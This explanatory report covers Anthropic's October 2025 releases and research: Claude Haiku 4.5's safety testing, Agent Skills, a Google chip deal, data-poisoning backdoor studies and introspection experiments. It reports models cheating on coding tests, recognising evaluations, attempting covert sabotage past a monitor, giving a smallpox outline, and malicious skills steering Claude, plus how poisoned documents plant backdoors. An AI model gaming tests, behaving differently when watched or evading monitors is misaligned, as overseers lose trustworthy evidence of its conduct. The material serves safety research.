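# Anthropic in October 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, introspection research and the dispute over US AI policy

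## The company, Claude Haiku 4.5, Skills and the Google chip deal

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells Claude, a family of large language models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier.

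Anthropic trains its models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, partly by rewarding answers that people or other AI models rate highly. With each major release, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety tests.

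The company's Responsible Scaling Policy links those tests to the terms of a model's release. In October 2025 the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards that became stricter as a model's capabilities became more dangerous. Anthropic's strongest models then had ASL-3 safeguards and its weaker ones ASL-2. By mid-2026 the company was applying the policy in different terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 assesses the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2, the ability to substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Regular Risk Reports now cover all of the company's models together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, follows the same scheme.

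The events of October 2025, in order:

- 9 October: Anthropic and two British institutes publish a study of data poisoning, the planting of harmful documents in the data from which a model learns.
- 14 October: David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by a company to serve its own interests.
- 15 October: Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5.
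- 16 October: It introduces Agent Skills.
- 21 October: Amodei replies to the company's critics.
- 23 October: Anthropic and Google announce a large expansion of Anthropic's use of Google's chips.
- 29 October: Anthropic publishes research on whether Claude can report on its own internal states.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

Haiku is Anthropic's small, fast class of model, for work such as customer service or coding assistance where delay and cost matter. The main selling point of version 4.5 was how quickly the price of a given ability had fallen. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Anthropic promised coding performance similar to that of Claude Sonnet 4, a state-of-the-art model five months earlier, at one-third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Developers paid $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part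 of a word). In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the programmer Willison (2026) described that price as relatively expensive even for its time. Anthropic also suggested having Sonnet 4.5, then its best coding model, break a problem into steps and assign them to several copies of Haiku 4.5 working in parallel.

Anthropic's two previous releases, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, both carried ASL-3 safeguards. To establish that ASL-2 was enough for Haiku 4.5, the company used "rule-out" tests, which check that a model stays well below the level at which the stricter tier would apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes the procedure. All of the tests were automated. Anthropic held no trials with human participants to measure how much the model helps people with dangerous work, and it brought in no experts to probe it. It also skipped the pre-release testing with government partners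 that earlier models had gone through, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. To avoid underestimating the model, it tested several versions, including some without the training to refuse harmful requests, and reported results for the version that scored highest on most tests.

The ASL-3 checkpoint for autonomy was whether a model could complete, unaided, a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic measured this with the hard portion of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Haiku 4.5 solved an average of 36.6% of the hard problems, below the 50% threshold, which supported its ASL-2 classification. Sonnet 4 had solved 36.7%, so the result also supports the launch post's claim about coding.

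For biological risks, Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, reasoning that a model of similar ability could also be released under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five tests. It did better on one long virology exercise (0.76 against 0.60, with Opus 4.1 at 0.85) but far worse on a second exercise of the same kind (0.17 against 0.58), and Anthropic concluded that it was not reliably good at designing genetic sequences. On the fifth test, which concerns evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the two models scored about the same, with Haiku 4.5 slightly ahead on the one part that models still mostly fail. In hacking, for which the policy set no formal threshold, Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 22.

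The software result leaves a comfortable margin. The biology case seems weaker, because any mistake in Sonnet 4's classification would carry over to it, and automated tests are a poor guide to how much a model would help someone in a real laboratory. Still, none of the scores is evidence that the model belonged in the higher tier.

To learn how Haiku 4.5 tended to behave, rather than what it was capable of, Anthropic relied mainly on an automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another. The auditor, Sonnet 4.5, starts from a short instruction that describes something to investigate. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), the user's messages and the output of imaginary tools, and it can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Sonnet 4.5 also scored 830 transcripts on 18 traits, including deceiving users, flattery,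 cooperation with terrorism and efforts at self-preservation. Each score is an average over all scenarios, including many in which the trait could hardly come up, so the scores are useful for comparing models but mean little on their own.

A smaller run of 31 instructions tested for subtler biases. In one conversation, the auditor gave Haiku 4.5 a table of invented performance figures for three anonymous models, and Haiku 4.5 picked Model B, which had the better results. When the auditor labelled Model A as a Claude model and kept the figures the same, Haiku 4.5 picked Model A and gave a different reason. It often added that it might be biased, and it did not favour Claude when the performance gap was large.

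Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour on the main audit than either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. In the launch post, Anthropic described the difference as statistically significant and the model as, "by this metric, our safest model yet". Anthropic was more guarded in the system card, where it called the result slightly better than Sonnet 4.5's and thought a slight real improvement likely, but added that "we are not confident in the finer-grained comparisons" needed to claim one. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still result from a fault that runs through the whole audit, and Anthropic had found such a fault.

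The fault was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of it in what it wrote in about 9% of the 830 transcripts. This was somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over three times as often as Opus 4.1, even though Anthropic had added a filter against unrealistic scenarios. In an earlier version of the audit without the filter, the rate was over seven times Opus 4.1's. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will get a good score that doesn't show how it behaves otherwise. The affected transcripts came from fairly diverse scenarios, mostly ones with more aggressive methods, and Anthropic thought they had probably affected most of the scores moderately.

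Haiku 4.5 had the best score of the three models, but it also said most often that it suspected a test. This weakens the "safest model yet" claim more than an equal rate of suspicion across the models would, since the ranking might then have held. The comparison with Opus 4.1 is affected most because those two models differ most in test awareness, while the lead over Sonnet 4.5 was small to begin with. The 9% figure counts only suspicions the model stated, so the true rate could be higher.

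Evaluation awareness affected another set of tests more seriously. Anthropic had earlier built three families of extreme scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 said it suspected a test in many runs of all three, and Anthropic assumed that it had the same suspicion in the rest without saying so. The company therefore withheld the full results as untrustworthy. It disclosed that behaviour was almost perfect apart from a handful of edge cases, which may have come from the model misunderstanding the scenario. It reasoned that a bad result would have been alarming, but a good one offers little assurance. That seems right, and it also applies, less strongly, to the main audit.

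One way around the problem is an interpretability audit, which examines a model's internal computations and so does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic had audited Sonnet 4.5 this way but did not audit Haiku 4.5, preferring to keep its interpretability researchers for frontier models. It still judged it very unlikely that evaluation awareness was hiding urgent problems, because the audit of the similar Sonnet 4.5 had been encouraging overall, Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well in use, and Haiku 4.5 was somewhat less capable. An automated review of the later stages of Haiku 4.5's training, including the period when the awareness emerged, also found nothing worse than familiar faults such as invented facts and overcomplicated code.

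The first two reasons are about a different model, Sonnet 4.5, which had been on sale for only two weeks when Haiku 4.5 came out, so its record in use was short. The third reason is stronger, because a weaker model can do less harm if the judgement is wrong. On a test of covert sabotage, in which a model must complete a hidden harmful task without alerting a monitor, Haiku 4.5 succeeded only occasionally, and when it reasoned in writing first, the reasoning generally revealed what it was doing. Together, these points make a decent case that nothing urgent was wrong, but they do not help rank Haiku 4.5 against Sonnet 4.5.

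Other tests in the same system card give a mixed ranking of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. On coding problems where a model could cheat, for example by writing a program that passes only the visible tests, Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 1%. On tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Haiku 4.5 cheated less often, at 30% compared with 53% for Sonnet 4.5. When the models were explicitly told not to cheat on these tasks, the rates were 23% for Haiku 4.5 and 20% for Sonnet 4.5.

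The improvement over Haiku 3.5, the previous small model, is much easier to believe. Haiku 3.5 had failed up to 25% of long conversations in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed 5% or less in every area. Cheating on the coding problems fell from 60% to 6%, and uneven treatment of opposing political requests fell from 38.7% to 5.3% in the default mode. These differences are too large to depend on what happened in 9% of the audit transcripts. There were exceptions, however. When asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, Haiku 3.5 refused, while Haiku 4.5 gave caveats and then a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline far too general to be of harmful use but wanted to correct this behaviour in later models.

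Haiku 4.5 remained Anthropic's small model for almost a year, until Claude Haiku 5.5 came out on 7 October 2026. The new model costs around 75% less to run on average, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that it refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5.

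Later Claude models have also shown evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic found it in about 6% of Claude Sonnet 5's audit transcripts, a substantial increase over earlier models, although the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour. The scenarios had changed too much since 2025 to compare that figure with Haiku 4.5's 9%. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5's rates were significant and that the awareness was "not always verbalized", which supports the concern about counting only what a model writes. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described verbalized awareness as in line with previous models. By then the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions per model, some with real software tools instead of imaginary ones, and Anthropic still listed realism first among its possible blind spots.

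### Agent Skills

The day after the Haiku release, Anthropic introduced Skills, a way to give its models specialised know-how without retraining them. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes programs, that Claude opens when a task calls for it. Opening skills only when needed saves space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at a time (200,000 tokens for Haiku 4.5), which a company's accumulated procedures could easily fill.

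The solution is to load the material in stages. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, published by Anthropic, gives the example of a skill for PDF files, which Claude could already read but had trouble filling in when they contained forms. When a session starts, only the skill's name and a short description enter the system prompt. If a user asks for help with a PDF, Claude opens the skill's main file, SKILL.md, which holds the general instructions. That file refers to a second one, forms.md, which Claude reads only if there is a form to fill in. The skill's folder also contains a small program that lists all the fields in a form. Claude can run it without reading its code or the PDF into the context window. An ordinary program does this job with less computation than a language model and in the same way every time. Because unopened files take up no space in the context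 window, a skill can be almost any size.

Willison (2025), writing from outside Anthropic, praised Skills on launch day in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

Skills also create a security risk, because they can contain code as well as instructions. Anthropic warned that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send a user's data elsewhere or take other unintended actions. It advised users to install skills only from sources they trust and to read the files of any others, looking especially for code and for instructions to contact outside websites. The company trains its models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the model reads, and Haiku 4.5 withstood 93.4% of such attacks in one set of tests with software tools. That training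 probably helps less with skills, because users install them so that Claude will follow them, which makes a hostile instruction harder to tell from a legitimate one.

On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025), the aim was to make skills easier for anyone to share and deploy, and other developers can now support the same folders in their own products. Wider sharing also means more skills from strangers, so the advice about trusted sources matters more than it did at launch.

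### The Google agreement

Training and running Claude takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to speed up machine learning calculations, and rents them out through its cloud business. On 22 October, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) reported that Anthropic and Google were negotiating, and the companies announced the agreement the next day.

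Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* confirms the figures that the press reported: up to one million TPUs, a value of tens of billions of dollars, and well over a gigawatt of capacity expected to come online in 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Google Cloud (2025) described the deal as the largest expansion of Anthropic's TPU use to date. One million is the maximum, so Anthropic could end up using fewer chips. The deal's value was several times what the company earned in a year at its October rate.

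Anthropic justified the expense by pointing to demand. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year at current rates had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. It said the extra computing power would also allow more thorough testing and alignment research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Google to access a million TPUs* (2025) gives the company's reasons for choosing TPUs as their performance for the price and its good experience with them so far.

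After the agreement, Amazon remained what Anthropic called its "primary training partner and cloud provider", and the two were working on Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of AI chips spread over several data centres in the United States. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). It said this approach was efficient and let it keep improving Claude while maintaining its partnerships across the industry. A buyer with three suppliers is also less exposed to a shortage at any one of them and can bargain over price, though Anthropic did not mention either advantage in its announcement. Anthropic also said it would continue investing in additional computing capacity to keep its models at the frontier.

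## The data-poisoning study

The first of the month's two research papers, announced on 9 October, concerned the security of pretraining. Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish, so an attacker may be able to get harmful documents into the training data. One aim of such data poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd word. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally.

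Earlier researchers measured these attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues planted lasting backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the data. If an attack's success depends on this share, larger models are harder to poison because they learn from more text. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might learn from 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the new study.

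Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, and it failed for every attack they tried. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich.

### The main experiment

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. Each size was trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its data, which gave 12 configurations. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which added another 12. They used three random seeds for each of the 24 configurations,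 so they trained 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Other backdoors could do more harm, but researchers can measure this one during pretraining, whereas many others show up only after further training. The team measured perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to having 20 equally likely options for each token. Random text scores higher than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly broken down.

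With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it did not work at any size. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the larger models' by roughly 400 to 500, while with 500 documents all four ended between about 355 and 460. Under the old assumption, the smallest model should have had the strongest backdoor because its data had the highest share of poison, but it had the weakest.

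The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest. The attack failed on the smallest model with 100 documents. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attack on the largest model would therefore have required more than 2,100 documents, but 250 were enough.

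### Other behaviours and later training

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so for further tests the team resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from intermediate checkpoints its developers had released. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The one exception was that when many poisoned examples fell into the same training step, the attack needed more of them to succeed, perhaps because the model has to be trained on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps.

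The backdoor trigger also worked less and less often as the team continued training Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The decline was slow, and its pace differed between the three cases they examined.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the backdoor required. The result also held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the language-switching version, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make that model's backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows roughly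 as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely grows. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

The figure of 250 is specific to one attack and one way of training. Changing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. The more general finding is that the number needed hardly grows with the amount of clean data.

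### The headline and its limits

Anthropic's headline for the work referred to poisoning "LLMs of any size". The Oxford co-authors' announcement, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025), similarly said "regardless of model size or training data volume". The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* was more careful, giving the range of model sizes and concluding only that attacks "could be more feasible than previously believed". Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that a few malicious files could teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways", which covers more than gibberish.

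The headline's "any size" goes beyond the evidence. The team tested nothing above 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. The trend over a twentyfold range of sizes gives some reason to expect the same result in larger models, but does not establish it. The behaviours planted in pretraining were also simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes both points, and adds that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic says further down in its own post that larger models and more complex behaviours remain open questions.

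The study's most important gap is post-training. A backdoor matters to users only if it remains in the finished assistant, and the pretraining experiments stopped before that stage. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested a simplified form of safety training, in which poisoned models learned to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This probably overstates the defence's effectiveness, because the training directly targeted the planted behaviour. But in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, three of four attacks measurably survived post-training when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Those three attacks caused gibberish, false beliefs and the leaking of prompts. The fourth, meant to unlock harmful answers, did not persist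 as strongly.

The researchers acknowledged that the paper might encourage attackers, but said that the attack was already in the literature, that they were releasing no code or data, and that "we do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". They also argued that openness favours defenders, who move second and can inspect both the dataset and the trained model, but only if they know that small amounts of poison are worth looking for. Anthropic added that the finding was of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty had always been getting any text into a training set, not the number of documents. This is a good argument for publishing, but it also makes the finding less alarming, because if the number of documents was never the main obstacle, a smaller number makes less practical difference than the headline implies.

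### What later studies found

A year later, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tackled the two largest gaps together in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. The finished models were agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made them issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

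The backdoor survived. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so testing their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

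All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens and so met the same number of poisoned documents. With the natural trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. That supports the most worrying part of the 2025 argument, that size offers no protection. The small number of documents is another matter. Hu and colleagues also tried much lower doses, with these results for the rare-string trigger after all post-training:

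| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the natural trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes. Comparing this with the 2025 result is not quite fair, because the stated shares imply that these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. Measured in tokens, the 2025 amount is closer to the row for 2,500 documents, but even there the backdoor had hardly any effect. The strong results took roughly half a million documents, the kind of quantity that the 2025 paper had called unrealistic. The results in the bottom row don't appear to follow a constant-number rule either, though each figure comes from a single training run and I would not read much into the jump at 1.7 billion.

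Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite relation, with larger models keeping less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured name. Poison making up 0.1% of the data raised that rate by about 19 percentage points at every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of this effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the post-training and most of the model sizes, so neither refutes the other, but together they show that larger models do not consistently retain poison better or worse.

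Before fine-tuning, the same data fit the 2025 result well. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens (0.01% of its data), and the 709-million-parameter model on about 280,000 (0.001%). Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the second model's poisoned share was ten times lower.

Graf and colleagues also estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text would get through the filters that developers apply to web data, so getting 250 documents into a training set could take 100,000 attempts or more. Some developers also have a model rewrite their web text before training. This rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the 2025 one, but it left about two-thirds of the false claims meaningfully intact.

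The poisoned share of the training data does matter for a different kind of damage, which is worse prediction of clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this effect in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, which did not consider backdoors. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share. Both C and a changed with model size and with how long training had run. This is consistent with the constant-number result, since a backdoor can work without any general loss of quality. If anything, it suggests that a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to notice as datasets grow, because the share falls, although the dependence on model size complicates that inference.

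Souly and colleagues had found that clean data made little difference to a backdoor, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in fine-tuning where it made one stronger. They told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

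Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so the model has no reason to connect the German with the name. Clean lists supply the contrast. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants. As clean data of the same kind grows without limit, the last term vanishes and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. That is a constant-number rule of a sort, reached by another route.

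But the kind of clean data matters. When the team replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German output disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, the model still needed about 500 poisoned ones, and when poisoned lists made up a very small share of the data, adding more clean data began to weaken the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where poison is far sparser and most of the clean text is unrelated to it, so the strengthening effect may not occur there.

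## Can Claude report on its own internal states?

On 29 October Anthropic published the month's second research paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by its researcher Jack Lindsey. Claude will readily describe what it is thinking, but its descriptions are weak evidence. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about inner life, so they can produce a plausible account of a mental state whether or not they have any access to their own. Reliable access would be useful because a model could, for example, report whether it suspected it was being tested. With Haiku 4.5, Anthropic could only infer this from what the model happened to write.

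In the paper, which Lindsey (2026) later reissued in revised form, a model shows introspective awareness if it can describe some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
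- Internality: the causal path stays inside the model. A model that reads its own last few sentences and concludes that it is obsessed with something does not qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered a fact about its own state by the time it reports it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly and calls this an important limitation. The indirect evidence depends on how the experimenter words the question. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while boosting the concept of love. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" as a standard opening and then add "love" because the boost made that the most likely next word, without having recognised anything. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a harder test, because boosting "love" does not obviously make "yes" more likely.

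### Concept injection

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer reads and updates a long list of numbers called activations. Concepts correspond roughly to patterns in these numbers, and adding such a pattern while the model is running steers its output towards the concept. Lindsey's method, concept injection, uses this to create an internal state whose content the experimenter already knows and can compare with the model's report.

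Take the word "dust". Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations, in one layer, on the last token before its reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words left a pattern, v, that was specific to dust. In a new conversation, the experimenter told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before that question until the end of the reply, Lindsey replaced the activations h in the same layer with

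h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection.

When "dust" was injected with α set to 2, about two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the model replied that it noticed a sense of dust that felt artificially prominent. At high strengths, the same pattern overwhelmed the model, and it reported a faint speck of dust as though it were looking at one. After an injection of "ocean", it failed in a subtler way, answering, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When "amphitheaters" was injected in a later layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word anyway and only then claimed a detection. That case fails on internality, because the model could have inferred the answer from its own odd sentence.

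Lindsey repeated the test with 50 randomly chosen words and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim a detection before mentioning the word, and name the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the nine released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. Models that had only been pretrained raised false alarms at least as often as they identified a concept correctly.

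Choosing the best layer and strength after the fact probably inflates the 20% figure a little, but the result is still hard to explain by chance. Zero false alarms in 100 trials implies a true false-alarm rate of at most about 3%, and a model that said "yes" by chance would also have to guess the word correctly.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations than introspection. The first is that an injection makes the model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say "yes" more often. The second is that the injection makes the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as dust, and claiming a detection is the easiest way to bring it up. In a variant of the prompt, the experimenter invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention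 the injected concept without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

The result depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

### Three further experiments

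Lindsey next tested whether models confuse an injected concept with something they have read. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated word, such as "bread", over the sentence's tokens. When asked what word it was thinking about, the model often gave the injected one, and it could still repeat the sentence exactly when asked. All nine models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey did not find this very surprising, since earlier work had shown that models hold abstract representations alongside the raw text.

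The experiment on disowned words is more interesting because the model isn't asked to look for an injection. Developers can write the start of a model's reply for it. Lindsey started the reply with an irrelevant word such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the planted reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the reply, did not have the same effect. So the model seems to check its earlier activations for something like an intention, and an experimenter can fool that check by altering them. The effect was strongest in a layer just past the middle, while detection worked best in a different layer, which suggests a separate mechanism.

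The last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word. In every model, the match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word, though it usually stayed above the baseline even when the model was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct order. Lindsey notes that this ability may not require introspective awareness. Of the four results, this one is the least relevant to whether Claude's reports are true.

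The experiments were not meant to show that Claude is conscious. Lindsey set aside whether AI systems have subjective experience and advised against strong inferences from the results. The results could arguably support a form of access consciousness, meaning that some information inside the model is available for reasoning and report, but they do not bear directly on whether the model has subjective experience. They are also evidence only that Claude detected and named the injected concept. The experiments had no way to check Opus 4.1's additional claims that an injected thought felt intense or moving.

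### Tests on open models

Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, which Anthropic does not give to outsiders, so later researchers mostly worked with open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) ran the test on two of the largest with 821 concepts. Detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen3-235B and 31.7% in Llama 3.1 405B, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. Correct naming peaked at 13.9% and 12.9%. Lindsey required a correct name, so Claude's 20% should be compared with the naming rates, although the two studies averaged and filtered their trials differently.

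A bias towards "yes" is a more serious problem than Lindsey's control suggests. In small models, it may be the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection into Llama-3.1-8B made "yes" more likely whatever the question, with a correlation of 0.999 between the introspective question and a factual one. The large Claude models did not show this in Lindsey's test, but Lederman and Mahowald found a narrower bias with questions that resembled the injection prompt. At one layer and strength, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had been injected as when asked about itself.

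In some layers, the rate for the real question was still clearly higher than for any of these, so the bias does not fully explain the Qwen results. However, Lindsey's control questions had nothing to do with injection and would probably have missed a bias of this kind in Claude. The absence of false alarms does not rule out such a bias either, because it appears only during injection.

Lederman and Mahowald also argue that the models detect that something is odd without identifying what it is. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the experimenters stopped injecting the concept at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but for injections in the middle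 and later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They propose that the model first detects an anomaly, and that continued injection then makes it talk about the concept, so that it appears to have identified what was injected. They compare this to a well-known psychological theory that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour after the fact.

Lindsey's data contain a hint of the same thing. Random patterns, at a strength comparable to α = 8, made Opus 4.1 report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible logic, and Lindsey suspected the model was making them up.

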